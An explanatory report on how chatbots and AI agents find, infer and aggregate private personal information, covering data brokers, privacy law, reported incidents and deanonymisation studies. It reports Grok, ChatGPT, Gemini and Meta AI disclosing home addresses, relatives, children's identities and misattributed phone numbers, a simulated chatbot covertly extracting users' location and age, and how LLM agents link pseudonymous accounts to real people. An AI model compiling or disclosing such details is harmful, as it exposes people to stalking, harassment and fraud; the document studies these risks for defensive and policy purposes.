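# Doxxing and people search by chatbots: how AI systems find, infer and compile private personal information

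## What doxxing is and what a chatbot adds to it

Doxxing means revealing or compiling someone's private identifying details, such as a home address, without their consent. The word began as hacker slang, from "docs", short for documents. Doxxing used to require someone with a grudge to search patiently through forums, public records and old web pages by hand. Journalists and investigators use much the same methods for other purposes in open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation that uses only publicly available sources.

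A search-enabled chatbot, which can query the web and use the results in its answer, does much of this work for anyone who types in a name. An agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with little human direction, can run a series of searches, each building on the last.

The worst harm is physical. In 1999 an American man bought a young woman's workplace address from a company that sold personal information, went there and murdered her. *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and 'Publicly Available Information' Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) describes that case and the decades of stalking, harassment and assault that followed, mostly against women and LGBTQ people, by attackers who used the same means.

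Wrong answers also cause harm. A stalker who goes to the wrong door endangers whoever lives there. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré tested xAI's chatbot Grok on 33 names, and a dozen searches brought up details of somebody else. More often the result is a nuisance. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses.

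Fraud is harder to attribute to doxxing. Democratic staff of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimated that four breaches at large data companies caused $20.8 billion in identity-theft losses, according to The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026). Those breaches were thefts of whole databases, so the figure suggests how much compiled personal data is worth to a fraudster but doesn't show how much fraud starts with a look-up of one person.

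### Where the details come from

People publish some of the raw material themselves, in old posts, CVs and photo captions. Others publish a lot of it too, such as an employer that puts up a staff page, a school that announces its prizewinners or a club that posts its race results. These publishers mean no harm, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Profiling for Pennies* that they rarely want to take the material down, because it serves their own purposes. Government records are another source. In the United States these include property filings, voter registers, marriage certificates, court documents and professional licences, many of which are open to the public.

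A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people it has no direct dealings with. *Understanding Data Brokers* (Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2026) lists their sources as public records, shop transactions, loyalty schemes, magazine subscriptions, warranty cards and, for some, other brokers. Most brokers sell to businesses, but the ones that matter most for doxxing run people-search sites, public websites where anyone can look up a named person's addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Sherman found records on sale for as little as $0.95.

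Selling all this is largely lawful in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that help decide whether someone gets credit, insurance or a job, but it generally doesn't cover a site that sells an address to a curious stranger. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in December 2024 to bring data brokers explicitly under the act, then dropped the plan five months later. The bureau cited a change of policy and commenters' doubts about its legal authority in its withdrawal notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission can still pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but its broker cases between 2022 and 2024 centred on location data that companies sold without proper notice or consent.

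The states have done more. *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026) counts seven states with laws specifically on data brokers, six of which require brokers to register. All seven exempt "publicly available information", which is a large gap because people-search sites get most of what they sell from public records.

In California, for example, residents can send one deletion request to more than 600 data brokers through a system run by the state's privacy agency. Brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. Over 325,000 people had signed up by July, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). But brokers may keep exempt records, which include information the government makes available to the public, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. A resident can therefore have a shopping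 profile deleted, but brokers can still sell their address if it comes from a property deed.

Two states have tried narrower fixes. Connecticut's new law does not extend the exemption to profiles that a company compiles from government records. In New Jersey, only judges, police officers, child protective investigators and family members who live with them can demand that a business stop disclosing their home addresses. Any state that goes much further can expect a First Amendment challenge, because publishing true information from public records is arguably protected speech.

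### Four routes to exposure

Chen and colleagues distinguish between privacy risks that come from what a model stored during training and those that arise when it works on outside material. Memorisation is of the first kind, while web retrieval, attribute inference and aggregation are of the second.

Marta is a nurse. In 2019 her running club published her phone number in a newsletter so that people could ask her about a charity race. Her hospital's website lists her ward, and the county holds the deed to her house. She also writes on a gardening forum under a pseudonym and has never mentioned her age or city there.

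**Memorisation** means that a model stores passages from its training data and can later reproduce them. If the training data included the newsletter, a chatbot may produce Marta's number without searching. It may also get a digit wrong, in which case people trying to call her would reach a stranger.

**Web retrieval** is simpler. The chatbot runs a search, finds the newsletter or a people-search listing, and copies the details. The page can be obscure. When the journalist Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for his own contact details, it gave him a real phone number and address, both out of date. They seem to have come from a PDF of a public-records request he had made ten years earlier (Novak, 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). In the Grok test, some answers credited a data broker, which Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, cites as evidence that chatbots can pass on what brokers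 sell.

**Attribute inference** means working out a trait, such as age or city, that a text implies but does not state. Marta complains on the forum about a ferry strike, says which week her magnolia opened and mentions the year she left school. Those details may be enough to infer her city and her age to within a few years. **Re-identification** means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person, such as connecting the forum account to Marta by name.

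**Aggregation** means combining facts from several sources into a profile that reveals more than any one of them. The hospital's page gives Marta's ward, the deed gives her address, and her forum posts mention that she gardens in the mornings after night shifts. Together they suggest when her house is empty, which nobody had published. Agents make the most difference here, because the work is in finding the pieces and deciding which belong to the same person. Chen and colleagues built an agent to audit people's exposure, starting from minimal details such as a name and an employer. Its profiles were more than 90% accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3.

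Suppose Marta now persuades the club to delete the newsletter. Web retrieval of that page stops, at least once search engines have dropped their copies of it. The people-search listing is still up. If she gets that removed as well, it may return, since brokers can re-aggregate and resell data faster than anyone can remove it, as the Public Service Alliance's *your address is a weapon* warns. (California's system tries to deal with this by making a broker delete the data again if it collects it again.)

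If she deletes the newsletter, a model that has memorised the passage still keeps it. Only the company can address that, by retraining the model or blocking the answer. Deleting the newsletter also doesn't stop a model from inferring the information, because the clues are in the forum posts. She could delete those, but she would have to guess which remarks gave her away.

Deleting a post removes one piece of personal information, but the remaining pieces are often enough to compile a profile. Deletion also comes too late if a service has already compiled one. In the incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, AI services often kept showing profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms, and only one indicated that it meant to address them.

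So deletion works best against retrieval, and only if every copy is deleted. This is a problem for privacy law, which relies heavily on a right to have particular records deleted.

### "It is already public"

Defenders of people-search sites, and now of chatbots, usually argue that these tools reveal nothing secret. Anyone can read the deed to Marta's house at the county office, and the deed will stay there even if a broker deletes its copy, so they conclude that the copy adds no risk.

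There is a good historical argument for this side. Novak points out that every American city used to deliver to each home a book with the phone numbers and addresses of nearly everyone who lived there, and people thought this was completely normal. If that was acceptable then, there needs to be an explanation for why one address in a chatbot's answer is an outrage now. Novak attributes the change to culture and doesn't think the newer attitude is necessarily wrong.

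Part of the explanation is that finding someone's records used to take more effort. Privacy scholars use "practical obscurity" for the protection that court papers had when they were kept in a back room and a visitor had to ask a clerk for them. Someone who wanted a record had to know roughly where its subject lived, go there during office hours and perhaps leave their own name. Sherman writes that a people-search site needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age, and that the search can be done from anywhere in the country. A chatbot removes some of the remaining work. People-search sites are cluttered and list many people with the same name, and Dupré found Grok efficient at checking their listings against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

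This protection was a side effect of keeping records on paper, which may be why so few laws replaced it when the records went online.

The other part of the explanation is who gets the information and on what terms. According to philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is breached when information leaves the setting and norms under which it was shared. The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender passes it to the recipient). Here are the five parameters for Marta's newsletter, for a phone book, and for a chatbot that answers a stranger's question about her.

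| Parameter | Club newsletter | Printed phone book | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her running club | The phone company | An AI company's chatbot |
| Recipient | Local runners | Households in the same city | Anyone who asks, anywhere |
| Subject | Marta | Each listed household | Marta |
| Information type | A phone number | Name, number, address | Number and address, possibly also relatives, workplace and inferred traits |
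| Transmission principle | For questions about the race | For getting in touch, with the option of an unlisted number | None that Marta agreed to |

The phone book shows that a home address is not secret by nature, so a rule that treats every address as a secret would be hard to defend. But it doesn't justify the chatbot's answer, because only the person whose address it is stays the same between the two cases. Calling a fact "public" describes where it can be found, without specifying who was expected to find it or for what purpose.

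Some evidence suggests that people do think this way. Chen and colleagues studied 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had pulled together information on students. Much of that information, such as names and schools, was often already public, but most of the relevant comments still expressed concern. However, an angry comment thread is a poor sample of the public, and the researchers used a language model to help sort the comments. These limits make the study weak evidence of how many people hold the norm, though it is still decent evidence that the norm exists.

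The theory also has a limit. Any new technology disturbs existing flows of information, as the phone book must have done. A breach of existing norms is a reason to object, but it has to be weighed against any good the new flow does.

### Legitimate reasons to look someone up

People search has real benefits. Reporters use property and court records to check whether an official is corrupt. When two US senators tried in 2023 to let members of Congress have information about themselves taken offline, 54 civil society groups objected that the public needs this kind of information to hold them to account. Process servers need addresses to deliver court papers to people who are being sued. A tenant may want to know whether the man offering a flat owns it. Families look for relatives they lost touch with decades ago. Francis adds fraud prevention and the pursuit of human traffickers, which industry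 groups think the debate neglects.

A process server and a stalker can ask a chatbot the same question, and the stalker can claim to be a long-lost cousin. The chatbot typically has only the user's word for who they are and why they are asking. Courts faced this problem well before chatbots. After the 1999 murder, the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled that an investigator who sells personal information must take reasonable care, especially when the investigator doesn't know the client or the client's purpose. Similarly, a 2026 amendment to Vermont's data broker law requires would-be users of brokered data to identify themselves and state their purpose.

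One way around this is to refer people to someone who can check. When Sherman asked ChatGPT where else an address might be found, its suggestions included lawyers, courts, process servers and licensed investigators, as well as public records and people-search services. Such professionals can help with a lawsuit, but they are less useful to someone who is looking for a lost sister and can't afford an investigator.

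This complicates the most obvious measure of a chatbot's caution, its refusal rate (the share of requests it declines to answer). A model that refused every question about a named person would protect Marta but also turn away the tenant and the reporter. Under OpenAI's privacy rule, or any similar rule, a model has to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones with little to go on beyond what users type.

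## Home addresses and phone numbers given out by Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT

Most of the evidence that chatbots give out private contact details comes from journalists who tested them and from people who started getting calls as a result. These cases don't show how often this happens, but they usually allow a reasonable guess about where the details came from.

### Grok and 33 private individuals

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that Grok had apparently given X users the home address of a well-known media entrepreneur. Dupré, a reporter for the site, then sent the free web version of Grok very short requests for the addresses of 33 people who weren't public figures.

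Grok immediately gave the person's correct, current home address for ten of the requests. For seven it gave an address where the person used to live, and for four a correct work address. In about a dozen cases it gave addresses and other details for somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names, and asked for more information to narrow the search. It refused one request outright. These counts add up to 34, which is more than the number of requests, so either they are approximate or at least one answer was counted twice. One such answer may be a list of several people that included the right person's current address.

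Grok answered roughly six in ten requests with the person's current home, former home or work address. Futurism didn't explain how it chose the names, and its reporters needed people whose addresses they could check. Even if the names had been a random sample, ten out of 33 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The test is good evidence that Grok gave out addresses readily, but it doesn't establish the exact rate.

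Dupré asked only for addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. One answer named several of a person's children. Someone who has left a violent partner can't keep her parents' addresses out of every database, even if she has kept her own new address out.

The chatbots probably searched the web and combined what they found, as the credits to a data broker suggest. Sherman notes that other details could have come from old personal websites or social media pages. Memorisation is a poor explanation for so many current addresses, because people move and training data goes out of date.

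ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined similar simple requests, citing privacy. Their makers also had access to the web, so the difference was probably policy. xAI's terms prohibit using Grok to violate someone's privacy.

xAI did not reply to Futurism, and it doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. There is one hint of a change. When Novak asked several chatbots for his own phone number in May 2026, Grok refused even after he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. It also recognised that he was asking about himself, which none of the others mentioned. But this was one journalist asking about one number, and Grok had refused once in the earlier test too.

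According to a February 2026 report, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1443*, Grok gave a performer's legal name and birthdate to users who hadn't asked for them. The performer had worked to keep both private, and reportedly later found impersonation accounts and stolen content under the legal name. The entry relies on a single report and doesn't establish whether Grok retrieved the name or had memorised it.

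Many outlets repeated the December findings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, the OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* lists them as an AI incident, but its text is an AI-generated assessment of press coverage and includes no new testing.

### Gemini and ChatGPT

Eileen Guo's May 2026 investigation in MIT Technology Review described several disclosures by the chatbots that had refused Dupré. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) notes that the investigation covered ongoing work by a PhD student and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

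In one case Gemini gave out a researcher's phone number that was hard to find with an ordinary search. Gemini may have retrieved it from an obscure page that a person would have given up before reaching, or memorised it during training. Retrieval seems somewhat more likely, since "hard to find" implies that the number was online somewhere, but only Google could confirm which happened.

How the chatbot found the information is much clearer in a second case, involving a professor's home address. ChatGPT first declined to give the address, then offered to search further and produced it from property records. It retrieved these from an official source on the web, so no data broker needed to be involved.

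That exchange also weakens the comparison in the Grok test, because a tester who stopped after ChatGPT's first answer would have recorded a refusal. Dupré's finding that three chatbots declined simple requests is still correct, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done a few turns later. The user in Guo's case needed no special skill or persistence, because ChatGPT offered to continue.

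Novak's results were also uneven. ChatGPT gave him outdated details about himself and the phone number of another man with the same name in the Los Angeles area. Claude refused, even when he pretended to have forgotten a number that Novak had once given him. The AI search engine Perplexity withheld his phone number but gave his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini declined to give a phone number and suggested email addresses that he publishes himself.

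He then gave Gemini a phone number that he shares freely and asked whose it was. Gemini named him correctly, while the other chatbots wouldn't. This did no harm, but a safeguard that stops a chatbot from giving out someone's number may not stop it from identifying the owner of a number.

### When the number belongs to somebody else

Chatbots have given out the phone numbers of people nobody was looking for. Guo reported that Gemini had presented the number of a software developer in Israel as a company's customer service line, and the developer began to get calls from the company's customers.

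*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how the Spanish engineer's misdirected calls began in August with an angry customer of an online pharmacy who wanted a refund. She apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, listed his number as the pharmacy's. Later messages were meant for a bicycle shop and a car-cleaning business. When he could confirm the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man trying to reach a restaurant about a job as a cook.

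The callers lost privacy too. Because of the chatbot's mistake, one woman thought she was writing to a clinic and sent him a question about a gynaecological treatment from an account that showed her name and photo.

Nobody has established why the chatbots give out this number. The engineer has had it since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a business. Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, reports two expert opinions. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots retrieve the number from web pages that associate it with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests that a model may generate the number without taking it from any particular business record. Models make some errors more often than others, so the same invented number can come up repeatedly.

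An old directory entry would explain one wrong business, or perhaps several in the same trade, but not obviously a pharmacy, a restaurant and a bicycle shop. Pure invention would explain the variety, but it would be odd for models from two different companies to invent the same number. Both the variety and the match would make sense if the number appears in some widely copied text, such as a website template, that both companies used for training, but this is a guess.

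Whatever the cause, a rule against revealing private details would not have helped either man, because the users asked for a business's phone number. That is a reasonable request, and a chatbot that always refused it would be useless as a directory. To avoid giving out wrong numbers, the chatbot should check each number against the business's own website, or say that it couldn't find one.

### Meta AI's suggested questions

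In the cases described so far, users typed the questions themselves, but Facebook has also suggested one. In September 2026 an American mother posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her young daughters, and beneath it Facebook displayed a suggested question for Meta AI about who the child was.

*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a mother who clicked on a suggestion from Meta AI and got an answer that named the girl in a video and her sister. The mother said that none of her posts on the account had made the children's names public. Much of the information came from relatives, including a grandmother who had posted a picture of a newborn. Later suggestions included one about the girls' ages, which Meta AI worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements.

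Another suggested question was where the mother lived. Tech Times UK's *Are You F***ing Kidding Me?* (2026) reports that, by her account, the answer combined old posts about places she had lived with newer information. The video had no location attached.

This is aggregation, and the evidence is fairly strong because the answers in her screenshots referred to the family's posts. It is unclear why Meta AI also showed a photo that she believed she had deleted years earlier. A relative may have kept a copy online, she may have been mistaken, or Meta may have retained the photo.

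Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) reports that Meta admitted it had "missed the mark" and said it had fixed the issue behind the prompts. According to Tech Times UK, Meta also told Yahoo Tech that the feature's answers use only information the user can already access. If so, the mother may have seen more than a stranger would, because she could open posts her relatives had shared only with family. Nobody seems to have tested what a stranger would have seen. But Meta's defence is also a version of the "already public" argument, and it doesn't address the aggregation of that information.

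Refusing to answer does not protect the child here, because Meta's own software suggested asking who she was. Even a user with no interest in her would have seen the suggestion.

### What EPIC asks of chatbot companies

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, published Sherman's proposals in January 2026. He wants chatbot companies to stop giving out home addresses, explaining how to find them elsewhere, and lobbying to keep it legal for companies to scrape and digitise public records, because he sees all three as contributing to doxxing.

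The first demand is the easiest to meet, since ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all refused when Sherman asked for an unspecified person's home address. That is an easier test to pass than a request about a real person. Sherman wants more chatbots tested, including those from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and would prefer guidelines from regulators to voluntary industry practice.

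Whether a chatbot should name people-search sites is a harder question. When Sherman asked where else he might look, Gemini immediately named particular sites. ChatGPT at first described only the types of source, then named companies when he asked a further question. He considers ChatGPT's answer slightly better because it adds a step. That is a small obstacle, and he accepts that anyone could find the same names with a search engine and that the brokers are to blame for selling the data. Withholding the names also makes it harder for people to remove their own listings, because they need to know which sites to contact.

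Sherman doesn't expect companies to accept the third demand. They train their models on scraped material, and a law that restricted the scraping of public records might restrict them as well.

### What an exposed person can do

The first step for someone whose address or phone number a chatbot has given out is to save the answer, with the date and any links. A link suggests that the chatbot retrieved the details from a page, and the most useful thing to do then is to get that page taken down. Without a link, it is harder to rule out that the model memorised the details, and the person has to contact the chatbot's maker.

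Google lets people request the removal of search results that show their phone number, home address or email address. Removal affects only Google Search, so the page stays online, where other search engines and chatbots can still find it. Google may also keep results it considers of public interest, such as government pages. People in some countries can use a separate procedure for Gemini to object to Google's use of their data or ask Google to correct a wrong answer about them.

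OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. Applicants have to supply evidence, including the questions that produced the details. OpenAI weighs each request against the public's interest in the information and doesn't promise to agree. Anthropic takes requests by email. In its September 2025 privacy policy, it says it will make a reasonable effort to correct inaccurate personal data in Claude's answers, but that this may not be technically feasible.

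These procedures are useful to someone who already knows what a chatbot says about them. The Spanish engineer found out only because a stranger sent him a screenshot. A request to one company also doesn't affect the others, so he would need to persuade both Google and OpenAI.

Californians can also use the state's deletion portal. Registered data brokers must check it for new requests at least every 45 days, so a request may remove a listing before a chatbot retrieves it. The portal covers a chatbot company only if that company is a data broker, and it doesn't cover exempt public records. Elsewhere, people can contact brokers one by one or pay a removal company such as DeleteMe to do it. DeleteMe sells more subscriptions when people worry about exposure, so it has a financial interest in any figures it publishes on the growth of the problem.

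### Where privacy law stops

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives residents the right to make a business delete personal information that it collected *from them*, which excludes most scraped data. Marta gave her number to her running club, not to an AI company, so even if she lived in California, she couldn't use this right to make the AI company delete it.

Like the data broker laws, the act excludes "publicly available" information. The exclusion covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is capable of outputting it. This ruled out the argument that a model contains only numbers, not personal information, but the exclusion for public information remained in place.

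In Europe, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even if it is already public, and a company that scrapes it needs a legal basis. Marta could object to the company's use of her number, and the company would have to stop unless it showed compelling grounds that outweighed her interests. She could then ask for erasure. An exception applies where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, but it seems unlikely to cover a nurse's phone number.

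In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled in *Google Spain* that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The same reasoning ought to apply to a chatbot that searches the web, but this is harder in practice. A search engine can drop a link, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time and may reach the same fact through another page.

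Memorised data is a bigger problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. A company can therefore argue that its model holds no personal data, and an individual has little more than a screenshot to prove otherwise.

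Wrong answers are also difficult to correct. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which seems to cover such answers. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's birthday wrong. But according to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person.

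Finally, the rights depend on a regulator that can enforce them. Authorities in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros for building a face-recognition database from photos scraped off the web. Clearview has no office in the EU and said European law didn't apply to it. Google, OpenAI and Meta are easier to pursue because they have European subsidiaries, but a small company that builds a people-search agent on somebody else's model may not be.

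## Working out who wrote a text: two experiments on inference and re-identification

Marta's posts on the gardening forum contain no name, number or address she could ask to have removed, but they may still reveal who she is. Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, measured how well language models can work out facts about a writer, and eventually a name, from text like hers.

### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

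Until 2023, most research on privacy and language models dealt with memorisation. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) established attribute inference as a separate problem. It is harder to contain than memorisation because a model can infer attributes from any text a user gives it, whether or not that text was in its training data.

The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They asked nine models to guess eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The correct answers weren't available, so two of the researchers read the profiles, wrote down what they could infer and scored their certainty. The two labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases, while the models had only the comments.

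The first guess of the best model, GPT-4, matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). It was most accurate on sex, at 98%, and least accurate on income, at 63%. It correctly named 86% of locations without a list of options.

The researchers made up the paper's examples, modelling them on real comments, so as not to expose anyone. In one, the writer mentions a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. A hook turn is a right turn that a driver makes from the left side of the road, after waiting there for the lights to change. Melbourne is known for them, and GPT-4 named Melbourne. The word "commute" suggests that the writer lives there and isn't just visiting. Anyone from Melbourne could have made the same inference, but a model has some local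 knowledge of thousands of cities.

The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, so it was around 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Some of the speed came from running eight requests at once, but anyone profiling people in bulk would do that too.

Next, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymising tool from Microsoft, which removed names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool helped most where a comment more or less stated the fact. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 78% to 64% on those of medium difficulty. Some comments, like the one about the hook turn, reveal a location without containing a place name that the tool could remove.

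The models rarely refused. Google's declined 10.7% of requests and Anthropic's 2.8%, while OpenAI's and Meta's declined none. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so another safety filter may have caused them.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that uses friendly conversation to secretly extract where the user lives, their age and their sex. It guessed correctly 59% of the time over 224 conversations, but a language model also played the user.

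### What the 85% leaves out

The profiles were unusually revealing because Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums that they expected to contain personal information, including many about particular cities. Even so, the researchers could label only about two of the eight attributes per profile with reasonable certainty. The 85.5% accuracy figure covers only those attributes, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be right about, for example, someone's income when two careful readers couldn't tell.

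The labels are also inferences. When both researchers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on over 90% of the attributes, but they could have agreed on wrong answers, and a model could make the same mistakes.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better ground truth because their participants stated their own age bracket, gender and country. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and had a model guess the three attributes from the rest. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and only 0.51 for age.

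Llama 3.3's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as evidence that a user was a man and fluent English as evidence that a user was American, so it misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as foreigners. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might do better. Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, report an average of 4.73 out of 5 for traits that their system inferred from real participants' public social media. But because Llama 3.3's mistakes followed stereotypes, an accuracy figure from one group of people may not apply to another.

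Memorisation probably doesn't explain the Reddit result. Staab and colleagues gave models the openings of 720 longer comments and checked whether they could reproduce the endings. The models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, web addresses and similar stock text. The researchers couldn't run this check on Anthropic's models.

### From traits to names

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that just three traits, postcode, birth date and gender, are together enough to single out 87% of Americans. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an online account.

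To score such a system, researchers have to know who owns each account. They don't know this for truly pseudonymous accounts, and finding out would mean unmasking strangers, which is the harm they are warning about. Some of those strangers would be whistleblowers or people hiding from an abuser.

Lermen and colleagues used accounts whose owners they could already identify. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, link to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the names, links and usernames from these profiles, then tested whether the system could link the accounts again. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the halves as separate accounts. They published neither their code nor the data.

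Understanding the results requires two measures, precision and recall. Suppose a system examines 1,000 accounts and names an owner for 500 of them, and 450 of those names are right. The other 50 names belong to people who have nothing to do with the accounts. **Precision** is the share of the system's answers that are right, which is 450 out of 500, or 90%. **Recall** is the share of all the accounts that it correctly identifies, which is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is very confident, but this lowers its recall.

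In the first set of tests, an agent received a summary of each profile and searched the web for its owner, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

| People the agent tried to identify | Number | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 25% |
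| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 27% |

Of the four tests, only the one on interviews used texts whose owners weren't known. Anthropic had published 125 conversations with scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already identified six of the scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. This test is the closest of the four to a real attack, but nobody could confirm the answers, so the researchers judged by hand whether each match was convincing.

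The second set of tests used no web search. The system summarised each account, found similar ones in a fixed pool, and had a model choose the best match and rate its confidence. The researchers could then adjust the confidence required for an answer and measure recall at a chosen level of precision.

| Accounts to match | Number | Size of pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% |
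|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| The same Reddit users in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| The same Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The older method comes from a 2008 study in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares lists of facts and gives more weight to rare ones, so an obscure film that appears on both lists is stronger evidence of a match than a blockbuster.

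The older method's near-zero scores exaggerate how much better language models are at matching. The method needs tidy data, and in the third test it had only a list of the forums each person used. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the original Netflix data, with pools of 1,000 users. Given eight slightly altered ratings per person, the older method found at least 98% of users and GPT-5 found 99%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 only 53%. So language models gain most of their advantage from turning ordinary writing into something they can compare. That is still a large change, since most of what people post is ordinary writing.

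### Would it work on someone who is hiding?

Lermen and colleagues accept that the Hacker News profiles they studied were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A person who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and probably mentions their employer and projects more freely than someone who is. The edited profiles left out the person's name but kept the names of institutions and even of colleagues.

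Splitting one person's history avoids selecting people who linked their accounts, but both halves were written under the same username, and a person with a secret second account may avoid their usual subjects there. The film test, which used only opinions about films, gives some idea of how the system performs with less information. At 90% precision, it found 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those with ten or more films in common.

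The researchers' main reply is that recall may be too high, but precision should carry over to ordinary accounts because there is no reason for a cautious system to make more wrong guesses about them. The results from the career discussions support this. The discussions contained little distinctive information, and the agent mostly gave no answer and named only one wrong person. However, five of its 18 answers about the academics were wrong.

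The argument is also flawed because precision falls when correct guesses become rarer, even if the number of wrong guesses stays the same. If the system in the invented example still named 50 people wrongly but found only 50 real owners, half of its answers would be wrong.

Precision also depends on whether the owner is in the pool at all. In the main matching tests, every account had a match to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for other cases:

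precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool. T is the share of those that the system matches correctly, and F is the share that it matches to the wrong person. N is the share of accounts without a match for which the system names somebody. In the example, T is 45% and F is 5%. If 9,000 accounts whose owners aren't in the pool are added, and N is also 5%, the system names another 450 people, all wrongly, and precision drops from 90% to 47%.

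Using this formula, the researchers estimate that a version of their system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To do that, it could wrongly name somebody for no more than about one in a million unmatched accounts. They tested 5,000 unmatched accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, more than 95% of the names the system gave would be wrong. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform when searching a whole website for a few identifiable people.

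Ko and colleagues reported a lower figure for everyday material. They gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations, with names and email addresses masked, and could confirm only one identification. Most of the conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group. The agent did better on 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, making 10 identifications that the researchers could corroborate. But the researchers had selected those histories because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests.

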